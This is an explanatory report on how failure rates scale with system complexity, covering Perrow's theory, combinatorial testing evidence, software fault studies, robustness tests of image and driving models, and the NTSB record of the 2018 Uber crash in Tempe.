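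A more basic difficulty is that almost any accident record can be made to fit Perrow's theory. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If an industry with few accidents is assumed to be loosely coupled, no safe industry can count as evidence against the theory. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right, or whether the long decline in crashes proves his opponents right. They propose rating the coupling and complexity of actual designs instead of whole industries. A fair test would require rating the designs before looking at their accident records.

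They still call the theory's basic argument about complexity "obvious and correct", since engineers cannot foresee or test all the interactions in a very complex system. Their best example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. This fits what Haug and colleagues mean by a failure, because every part worked as specified but the designers had not considered how the legs and the engine software would interact.

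Perrow and his critics agree that complexity makes unforeseen interactions more likely, but disagree on how much designers can do about them. Neither side estimates how fast accidents increase as a system grows.

### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Bianchi and colleagues argue that AI will have normal accidents too. They consider modern AI highly complex, citing the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They also point out that older translation software worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the output of each one, whereas a single network now does the whole job without those checkpoints. AI Safety Book, an online textbook, also places AI among the complex systems that cannot be analyzed one component at a time.

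Bianchi and colleagues were more cautious about coupling. They rated AI as loosely coupled because few systems at the time passed one AI model's output to another, but they expected this to change. They warned that a driverless car combined with a large language model would meet both of Perrow's criteria. Waymo now partly combines the two, but the coupling is looser than they described because its language model only supplies hints and does not control the car. Bianchi and colleagues suggested loosening the coupling by asking a person to confirm an action, which is practical for a voice assistant ordering toys but not for emergency braking.

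They add two properties to Perrow's list. One is incompleteness, meaning that AI models have limited accuracy and often do worse on unfamiliar data. The other is availability, since anyone can download a model but few people can build a reactor. They write that easy availability "exponentiates the risk probability". But if each copy has the same failure rate and does the same amount of work, a thousand copies will produce a thousand times as many failures as one, so failures grow in proportion to use. They also warn that a faster model makes more errors in less time, but the number of errors per answer stays the same.

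### How many conditions have to coincide

A fault is a mistake in the software, and a failure occurs when certain conditions trigger it. Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several colleagues wanted to know how many conditions it usually takes. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when its power is on "High" and its timer is at 20 minutes, which is a fault that needs two conditions. If the oven failed at 20 minutes on any power setting, the fault would need only one.

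NASA (2012) gives the example of a program that fails when an altitude setting is zero and a volume is below 2.2. A tester who tried an altitude of zero with a volume of 5, and then a high altitude with a volume of 1, would miss the fault because each test meets only one of the two conditions. A test with an altitude of zero and a volume of 1 would expose it.

*Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001) provided the first large set of records. It covered 342 US recalls of software-controlled medical devices over 15 years, for software failures that had caused no death or injury. Only 109 of the recalls had enough detail to show how many conditions were needed to reproduce the failure. Of those, only three needed more than two conditions, and none needed more than four.

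Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, then read 194 reports of critical bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 reports about the Apache web server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo added 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. Bryce, Lei and colleagues (2010), in *Combinatorial Testing*, put these results beside a later set on network security software. The table gives the percentage of faults that needed no more than the stated number of conditions:

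| Software | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

None of the recorded faults needed more than six conditions. If most faults had depended on an exact combination of every input, as in the worst case of the counting argument, the percentages would have stayed near zero up to a much larger number of conditions.

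Some famous software failures also had simple triggers. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of the earlier Ariane 4, and the software could not convert the larger number. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero, which crashed the network and disabled the ship. By contrast, the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft's software locked up after a complicated series of events.

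Kuhn and Reilly suggest that the browser and server faults took more conditions to trigger than the medical device faults partly because the programs were larger. The NASA data system does not fit this pattern, since it was a large distributed system still in development, but 93% of its recorded faults needed at most two conditions. In a tutorial, SBA Research (2019) notes that the curves have a similar shape across different kinds of software, but asks why the server faults were more complex than the medical ones. There are too few records to settle whether program size explains the difference.

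The counts probably make faults look simpler than they are. A fault that needs twelve two-way conditions will appear in only one of every 4,096 combinations. People will seldom encounter it, and those who do may be unable to reproduce it or describe it properly. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that users may have reported the easy bugs first. Other errors make faults look more complex, because server reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps one or two mattered. The finding that no fault needed more than six conditions is therefore reliable only for faults that somebody noticed and described well.

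NASA's Remote Agent, which planned the operations of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help, is the closest of these systems to AI. It was an experimental expert system, so it followed written rules. According to Kuhn and Reilly, testers who covered every pair of input values found 88% of the errors that prevented it from producing a correct plan, but only 50% of the bugs in the interface to its planning engine. The testers did not try larger combinations, so nobody knows how many input values must combine to trigger the other half.

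### Eight tests for a million combinations

A machine with 20 on/off conditions has 1,048,576 possible combinations. If every fault depends on at most two conditions, a tester has only 760 pair settings to cover, because there are 190 pairs of conditions and each pair has four settings. Each test covers 190 of these settings, one for each pair.

Eight tests are enough to cover all 760. In test 1, every condition is off. For the other seven tests, the tester gives each condition its own set of four tests in which it is on. Condition A might be on in tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, and condition B in tests 2, 3, 4 and 6. The plan works for any two conditions:

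- Both are off in test 1.
- Both are on in at least one test, because two sets of four cannot avoid overlapping when there are only seven tests to choose from. A and B overlap in tests 2, 3 and 4.
- Each is on at least once while the other is off, because the two sets are the same size but not identical. A is on alone in test 5, and B in test 6.

There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so the same eight tests can handle up to 35 conditions. Going from 20 conditions to 35 multiplies the number of combinations by 32,768, to over 34 billion, but requires no extra tests.

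Testers call this pairwise testing, and it also works when conditions have more than two values. Bryce and colleagues describe an online shop with three options each for login, membership, discount and shipping. These options make 81 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair. Larger interactions take more tests. LogiGear Magazine gives an example in which 13 tests cover every three-way combination, while testing all combinations would take 1,024. A device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10^20 combinations. Kuhn and Reilly put the number of tests needed to cover all its pairs at 180, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering all four-way combinations might take 20,000.

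Eight tests would still be weak evidence that a system is safe. In the network security software, 38% of the recorded faults appeared only when three or more conditions combined. A test that triggers a fault is also useful only if somebody notices the wrong result, and a wrong number on a screen is harder to notice than a crash unless the tester has worked out the right number beforehand. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions, but warns that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

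These records also help with the claim that failure modes multiply. The table below counts how many settings could trigger a fault if it always needed a fixed number of two-way conditions:

| Conditions needed | Possible triggers with 20 conditions | Possible triggers with 40 conditions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 760 | 3,120 | 4.1 times |
| 3 | 9,120 | 79,040 | 8.7 times |
| 4 | 77,520 | 1,462,240 | 19 times |
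| 6 | 2,480,640 | 245,656,320 | 99 times |
| All | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | about a million times |

Doubling the number of conditions more than doubles the possible triggers in every row, so the opportunities for failure grow faster than complexity even if faults need only two conditions. But the number of actual faults depends on how many mistakes the programmers made, so a program with 3,120 possible triggers may have two faults or two hundred.

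### Do larger programs have more faults per line?

Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson studied this in 2000, using two releases of an Ericsson telephone switching system. Other researchers repeated the study in 2007. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated it again with five releases of another Ericsson system and compared all three studies. Each release of their system was made up of modules (separate units of code) and had between 1,523 and 5,369 recorded faults.

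If faults grew faster than program size, larger releases would have more faults per thousand lines of code. The five releases had 2.61, 2.41, 1.71, 2.52 and 4.30 faults per thousand lines. Dividing each release's fault count by its density gives the amount of code. The largest release, with about 2.4 million lines, had the lowest density, 1.71, while the smallest, with about 600,000 lines, had a density of 2.52. Five releases of one system are too few to establish a law, but they show no sign that faults grow faster than program size.

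Within each release, a module's size was a poor predictor of how many faults it had. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation in the 2007 study was 0.62, which means that size accounted for less than 40% of the variation. Faults were concentrated in particular modules. In the 2013 study, the 20% of modules with the most faults contained 63% to 80% of the faults found before release but only 23% to 32% of the code.

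In four of the five releases, modules of over 20,000 lines had the fewest faults per line. The exception had only three such modules. *The theory of relative dependency* reports that, in recent studies, smaller modules have repeatedly had more defects for their size. This would mean that faults grow more slowly than module size. If quadrupling a module's length only doubled its faults, for example, its faults per line would fall by half.

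Part of this effect may be an illusion. If every module had ten faults regardless of size, a module of 1,000 lines would have ten faults per thousand lines, and one of 10,000 lines would have only one. Galinac Grbac and colleagues warn of this problem and mention that Koru and colleagues have proposed a method that avoids it. The Galinac Grbac sample is also biased because it includes only modules with at least one reported fault. Leaving out short modules with no reported faults makes short modules look worse than they are.

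If the effect is real, coupling might explain it. *The theory of relative dependency* tests the hypothesis that smaller modules have proportionally more connections to other modules. Dividing a program into ten modules creates 45 possible connections between them, while dividing the same program into a hundred creates 4,950, which gives programmers more places to misunderstand each other. If coupling is the cause, lines of code would be the wrong measure of complexity for testing Perrow's theory, which concerns interactions.

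Fault counts are also a poor guide to the failure rate. According to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a small proportion of faults causes most failures in use, because people trigger some faults constantly and others almost never. In Fenton and Ohlsson's study, the modules that contained nearly all the faults found before release had almost none in operation. In both later studies, however, modules with many faults before release also tended to have many afterwards. One possible reason is that testers examined some modules more thoroughly than others.

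### Why learned systems may be different

Kuhn and Reilly specify that pairwise testing requires conditions that testers can list from the software's specification. A microwave oven's specification can list its power settings and timer values, but no specification lists everything a car's camera may see. Testers could treat each pixel as a condition and cover every pair of pixel values, but they would learn almost nothing, since two pixels are too few to show an object such as a plastic bag. They could instead write their own list, with entries such as rain, darkness, a freeway and a plastic bag. Pairwise testing would then cover a bag in the rain and a bag in the dark, but not conditions the testers had failed to list.

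Conditions with many possible values, such as speed, are also hard to test. Nobody can test every speed from 0 to 65 miles per hour, so testers divide the speeds into groups, try one or two from each, and assume that the software will work at the others. This is often reasonable for written rules, because the same line of code handles the whole group. There is no such assurance with a learned model, which may recognise one white bag and miss another that looks the same to a person. A successful test of "bag in the rain" therefore covers only the images that the testers used.

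Driving also depends on the order and timing of events. Kuhn and Reilly write that their approach would not be effective for most real-time software that depends on sequences of events, although it might help with parts of such software. A car that handles a cyclist and a parked van correctly can still fail if the cyclist disappears behind the van for two seconds.

Learned systems are also harder to change safely. A programmer can correct a written rule for lidar readings without changing the separate rules for camera readings. Training, however, adjusts a model's parameters together, so a change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem as "changing anything changes everything" and called it entanglement.

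A simple model with two inputs shows how this happens. Suppose it estimates the distance to a vehicle by averaging a camera reading and a lidar reading. Their errors are independent and equally large on average, so training gives each a weight of 0.5. Engineers then install a camera whose typical error is half as large. To minimize the estimate's average squared error, retraining weights each reading in inverse proportion to its own average squared error. The camera's weight rises to 0.8 and the lidar's falls to 0.2, although the lidar has not changed.

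The new model's average squared error is 60% lower than the old model's. But suppose an unusual bus still fools the camera, which places it 10 metres too far away, while the lidar measures the distance correctly. The old model would have been wrong by 5 metres and the new one is wrong by 8, so the upgrade has made a rare error more dangerous. Engineers would need to repeat any test they had run on the old model with this bus, along with every other test in which the lidar had compensated for the camera.

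## Laboratory tests: unusual inputs and larger models

Nobody can list everything a car's camera may encounter, so researchers who study learned models choose one kind of unusual input, such as a bus on its side or a wall across the road. They then measure how many more errors a model makes than on ordinary inputs. If they run the same test on small and large models, they can also check whether errors on unusual inputs increase with model size.

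### Familiar objects at strange angles

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that gives each picture one of 1,000 labels. It is right about 77% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The team rendered digital models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. The classifier labelled 83% of the ordinary upright views correctly, so the computer graphics did not explain its errors on other views.

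The team then turned each object to random angles and placed it at random positions in the camera's view. For the median object, the classifier got 3.09% of these images right. Turning an object by about ten degrees could make a right answer wrong, while brighter or dimmer lighting made little difference. The wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 labels. The classifier's typical confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, so discarding low-confidence answers would have removed many errors, along with some correct answers.

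The 3.09% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would fail in traffic, because the team sampled all angles equally, regardless of how often each occurs there. An upside-down bus counted as much as an upright one. Some of the random images also showed the object far from the camera, and the correct answers clustered among the closer ones. Suppose one bus in a million is upside down, and a classifier misreads 97% of upside-down buses and 0.1% of upright ones. In a million encounters, we should expect about one error from upside-down buses and 1,000 from upright ones.

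Most of these failures belong to a single failure mode, in which the classifier recognises objects poorly from unfamiliar angles. The problem was still not easy to fix. When Alcorn and colleagues added misread images of the 30 objects to the training data, the classifier improved little on other objects of the same kinds.

### Damaged pictures and hard photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs damaged in 15 ways, including blur, digital noise and simulated weather. They found almost no change in relative robustness from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet (2015). The newer classifiers were much more accurate on clean pictures, but damage reduced their accuracy by about as much as it reduced that of the older ones.

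Another test, ImageNet-A, uses 7,500 unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its makers ran a ResNet classifier on photographs that people had uploaded and tagged, then deleted every picture that it labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence. That classifier's very low score on the remaining pictures results from this selection and does not show how often it makes mistakes in general. The test is more useful for checking whether later classifiers can handle pictures that an earlier one got wrong.

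For ObjectNet, volunteers and paid contributors photographed objects while the organisers controlled the background, rotation and viewpoint. Classifiers did much worse on these pictures than on ImageNet, partly because of the unusual angles. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that accuracy rose by around 20% to 30% when the classifier received the object without the cluttered scene around it. A gap of at least 15% remained.

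Inputs crafted to deceive a model are a separate problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that a tenfold increase in model size cut the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data cut it by 3.2%.

### What newer models do with rotated objects

Larger classifiers did not quickly solve the problem of recognizing rotated objects. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports accuracy drops of 14.5% to 45.5% across several networks. *Objaverse* (2022) repeated the Auburn design with CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with captions, and also found steep drops at unusual orientations.

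Neither study compared the networks with people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave both the same task. They showed 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, and asked for a choice between two labels, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the participants:

| Participant | Upright | Rotated |
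|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 0.04 seconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The last four are vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. Gemini nearly matched people who had unlimited time, while Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing. The quantity of training data does not explain the differences. The best of the five image classifiers was trained on 3.6 billion images but scored only 70.1% on rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have had different training data or may make better use of the two labels offered, but they could not tell which.

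The rotated images were a somewhat unfair test of the networks, since the researchers had chosen nearly half of them because another classifier, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. On the rest, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, much better than 67.1% but still well below the human score.

The networks also tended to fail on the same images as each other, while people made different mistakes. Alcorn and colleagues had also found shared failures. Of the images that fooled Inception-v3, 99.9% fooled AlexNet and 75.5% fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs. This makes a second network less useful as a backup, just as a second sensor is less useful when spray blinds both the camera and the lidar.

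More recent tests have also shown other weaknesses. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that current vision-language models can recognise a rotated picture when shown one, but often cannot work out from the original how it would look upside down. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 47.6% on scenes with one item that people notice at once, such as a large circle among small ones. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), which tests models on pictures that go against common sense, the open model LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 24% at recognising anomalies and 36% on counterintuitive objects. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and LLaVA-NeXT-8B is small, so these scores probably understate what the best models can now do.

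### Unexpected objects on the road

Some researchers test programs directly on road scenes. In anomaly segmentation, a program marks every pixel that belongs to something unexpected. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) distinguishes anomalies, which are absent from the training data, from obstacles, which appear in it. For example, a traffic cone would usually be an obstacle, and a wardrobe would be an anomaly.

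One common measure is the false-alarm rate when the program is sensitive enough to find 95% of the anomalous pixels. The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lowered this rate without retraining, by 2.43 percentage points compared with an earlier method on a test with small road hazards. The best overall results still came from programs trained on examples of odd objects. Researchers can therefore reduce these errors, and training on some odd objects seems to help programs detect others. Most such tests use flat pictures, but Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, added lidar measurements and sequences of readings over time, which are closer to what a driverless car receives.

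*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The simulator shows what a car would do next, which marking pixels does not. The researchers built 100 pairs of short routes, each pair with the same location and traffic. One route contained a familiar situation and the other an unfamiliar version of it, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Because nothing else differed, the researchers could attribute any drop in performance to the change.

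On average, the models' success rate was 22.8% lower on unfamiliar routes than on familiar ones. This is a relative drop, so a model that succeeded on 50% of familiar routes would succeed on about 39% of unfamiliar ones. The average failure rate across the seven models rose from 37% to 52%.

The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four best models closely, using a combined score out of 100 for driving quality and success. When the models only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, the score fell by 7.2% on average. When they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout, it fell by about 34%. When they had to behave in an unfamiliar way, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, it fell by 54%. All four did well at ignoring irrelevant oddities, such as a crowd standing safely on the pavement.

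Some errors arose in perception and others in planning. In one case, the lidar readings clearly showed an obstacle, but TransFuser++, the only one of the seven models to use lidar, did not detect it. In another, the same model correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors cannot explain why its score on blocked roads fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++ also misjudged the angle of a badly parked car but sometimes still drove around it safely. An image test can therefore overstate the danger of an error, because it ignores how the rest of the car responds, or understate it, because it leaves out mistakes in planning.

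The most extreme test put a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from nearly 100 to zero. Such walls are very rare on real roads, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real driving. CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and the seven models are research systems rather than commercial products. A separate checking layer like Waymo's might have prevented some of these crashes.

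The scoring has limits too. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), which builds on Fail2Drive, warns that the usual driving score can favour a model that forces its way past an obstacle. Measures based on reaching a destination have a similar fault, because a robot that correctly stops in front of a gap too narrow to pass through gets the same mark as one that fails.

### Do errors on unusual inputs rise or fall?

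Errors on unusual inputs can become less common and still make up a growing share of all errors. Suppose an old model misreads 20% of familiar inputs and 40% of unusual ones, while its larger replacement misreads 5% and 20%. The replacement makes half as many errors on unusual inputs but only a quarter as many on familiar ones. If one input in a hundred is unusual, somebody who studied only the errors would see the share from unusual inputs rise from about 2% to about 4%, even though there were fewer of them.

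Much of the evidence on image models fits this kind of pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for many models and several kinds of tasks, including labelling satellite images and identifying wild animals. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too. The relation held across model designs, training times and amounts of training data, but it was weaker for some kinds of artificial image damage and for the Camelyon17 set of tissue images.

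*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that larger text search models handled unfamiliar data better, but that this ability improved more gradually with size than ordinary performance did.

The results of Gerstenecker and colleagues allow a similar comparison for driving. The table lists their seven models in order of success on familiar routes:

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Percentage points lost |
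|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 |

Models that drove better on familiar routes generally also did better on unfamiliar ones, but their performance dropped more. UniAD failed on 64% of familiar routes and 72% of unfamiliar ones. PlanT 2.0 failed less often on both, but its failure rate nearly tripled, from 15% to 42%. Among the top four models, however, success on familiar routes barely predicted success on unfamiliar ones. The models differ in design and in the information they receive, so the table compares them by driving performance, not by size.

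### Where larger models did no better, or worse

Larger models do not always do better on unusual inputs. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested standard classifiers of several sizes on data that differed from their training data. Larger classifiers did no better on Camelyon17 or on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. On satellite images, the first increase in size helped, but later ones did not.

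The likely explanation for the Waterbirds result is that the background is a good clue during training. If nearly all the water birds in the training pictures appear over water, a classifier can score well by recognising water. A larger classifier can recognise water even more accurately, but that doesn't help it identify a duck on a lawn. For that, it would need training pictures in which the bird and the background don't match.

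Larger models can also be less stable. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) measured how often models changed their answers to questions about pictures when text was laid over the pictures. The smallest version of Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, changed 25% of its answers. The versions with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters changed 49%, 39% and 39%. On the unaltered pictures, however, the 8-billion version was more accurate than the 2-billion version, at 44% compared with 36%.

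This is the clearest case here of a weakness that was greater in larger models, but it did not grow steadily with size, since the 4-billion-parameter version was the least stable. A changed answer is also not necessarily wrong. On another set of questions, larger models changed more answers from right to wrong, but also more from wrong to right. Stability alone is not a sign of quality, because a model that ignored the picture completely would never change its answer.

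### Waymo's study of scale

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, asked whether larger models drive better. The team, at Waymo, trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters to predict how road users would move. The data covered about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by people. As the amount of computation used for training (*C*) grew, the prediction error followed this curve:

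L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The second term, *L∞*, stays constant however much computation the engineers use. The best results came from increasing the size of the model and the amount of data together. With ten times the computation, this meant a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data.

The team then adapted the models to drive a simulated car through 30-second scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. At each step, the program produced 128 possible paths and picked one close to the others, with an adjustment for progress along the route. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures again fell towards a constant as training computation grew.

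Suppose a small model fails in 100 scenes, that 20 of those failures are the constant, which more computation doesn't reduce, and that each tenfold increase in computation halves the rest. The number of failures will fall from 100 to 60, then 40, 30 and 25. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the last and removes fewer failures, but the number of failures never rises.

Baniodeh and colleagues do not know what causes the constant. Some behaviour may be impossible to predict, such as whether an undecided pedestrian will cross. But they mainly suspect too little data, overlapping training examples, and an overly simple description of each scene. If they are right, engineers could lower the constant.

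The study is good evidence against a general rule that larger driving models fail more. But the models received the positions, speeds and sizes of road users as a ready-made list, so the study did not test for perception errors such as misreading a plastic bag or missing a pole. The published failure curve also combines collisions with cases where the car held back too long. The range of computation was too narrow to establish that failures follow this curve in general.

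Baniodeh and colleagues review mixed results from other researchers. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that driving improved with more data, and improved significantly when the data included more rare scenarios. Yao and colleagues reported in 2025 that their largest models overfitted, meaning they matched the training data too closely to do well on new data. More data of the right kind may therefore matter more than model size.

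### Errors that come and go

A model may also fail on an input once and succeed on it the next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied such errors in language models. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the inconsistent part, as when its answers are scattered. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all its errors are inconsistent.

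Researchers tested several sizes of Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, inconsistency accounted for a smaller share of the remaining error on easy questions, but its share stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. Errors also became more inconsistent when models reasoned longer or took more actions, both in these tests and in others on science questions and programming.

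The inconsistent share of error can rise while the amount of inconsistent error falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40 on hard questions, half of it inconsistent, and a larger model has an error of 0.20, 60% of it inconsistent. The inconsistent part has fallen from 0.20 to 0.12. Hägele and colleagues give evidence that the character of failure changes with model size, but their results do not show that the amount of failure rises.

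Inconsistent errors are still hard to catch in testing. If a system fails on a particular input one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten tests have a 35% chance. The experiments did not involve driving, and a driving network may respond identically to identical sensor readings. But the readings differ on every trip past the same object, so a car could still brake for the object on one trip and hit it on another.

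In one experiment, averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to their number, so an average of 32 had about a thirty-second of the variance of a single answer. The bias did not change. A car can compare many possible paths before it moves, as Waymo's simulated cars did, but it cannot undo a turn and try again.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models that do equally well on the same test can also differ in the clues they rely on, so they may behave differently in use when those clues no longer occur together. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

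The roadworks in CARLA show how this happens. In the standard simulator, a large warning sign and a row of cones mark a closed lane. A model could learn to change lanes because of the sign, the cones or the blocked lane itself, and the standard test would not show which. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the clues separately. Without the main sign, the combined score of TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones, which was not apparent from its perfect score in the standard test. It fell from 100 to zero when the cones were removed and only the sign remained.

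Overall scores can be just as misleading. SimLingo did slightly better than TransFuser++ on familiar routes, with a success rate of 79.3% compared with 78.5%, but it did worse on unfamiliar routes, failing 45% of the time compared with 39%.

Two versions of the same model can also differ in this way, so old tests still need repeating after retraining, even if the test score hasn't changed.

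## The incidents first offered as evidence, checked against the record

Haug and colleagues open their paper with six incidents, presented as cases of complex systems in situations that nobody had planned for. Two involve IBM game-playing programs. The others are an image classifier that mistook a dog for a wolf, driverless cars that misread plastic bags, a false missile warning, and the crash of an Uber test car. Only the Uber crash killed anyone, and it has the most detailed public record.

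### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no pedestrian crossing. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Uber's automated driving system (ADS) was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

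The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It tracked her from then on but never labelled her a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
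|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

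The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

Whenever the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. If a person is 25 feet to the left of a car's path and one second later is 20 feet from it, she is approaching at 5 feet per second and will reach the path in four more seconds. Without the first position, the software cannot calculate her speed and treats her as stationary. The software planned to steer to the right of Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

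Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It did not account for pedestrians crossing where there was no marked crossing, so it could predict her path only from her speed, and only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian from one moment to the next.

A person crossing the road between junctions is not an unusual input. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Haug and colleagues class the crash as an "overlooked known", something obvious that the designers forgot. But it was worse than an oversight, because Uber had prepared its operators for this hazard and not its software.

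### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert her until the delay had ended.

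After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If that was not enough, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The car had already slowed a little, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

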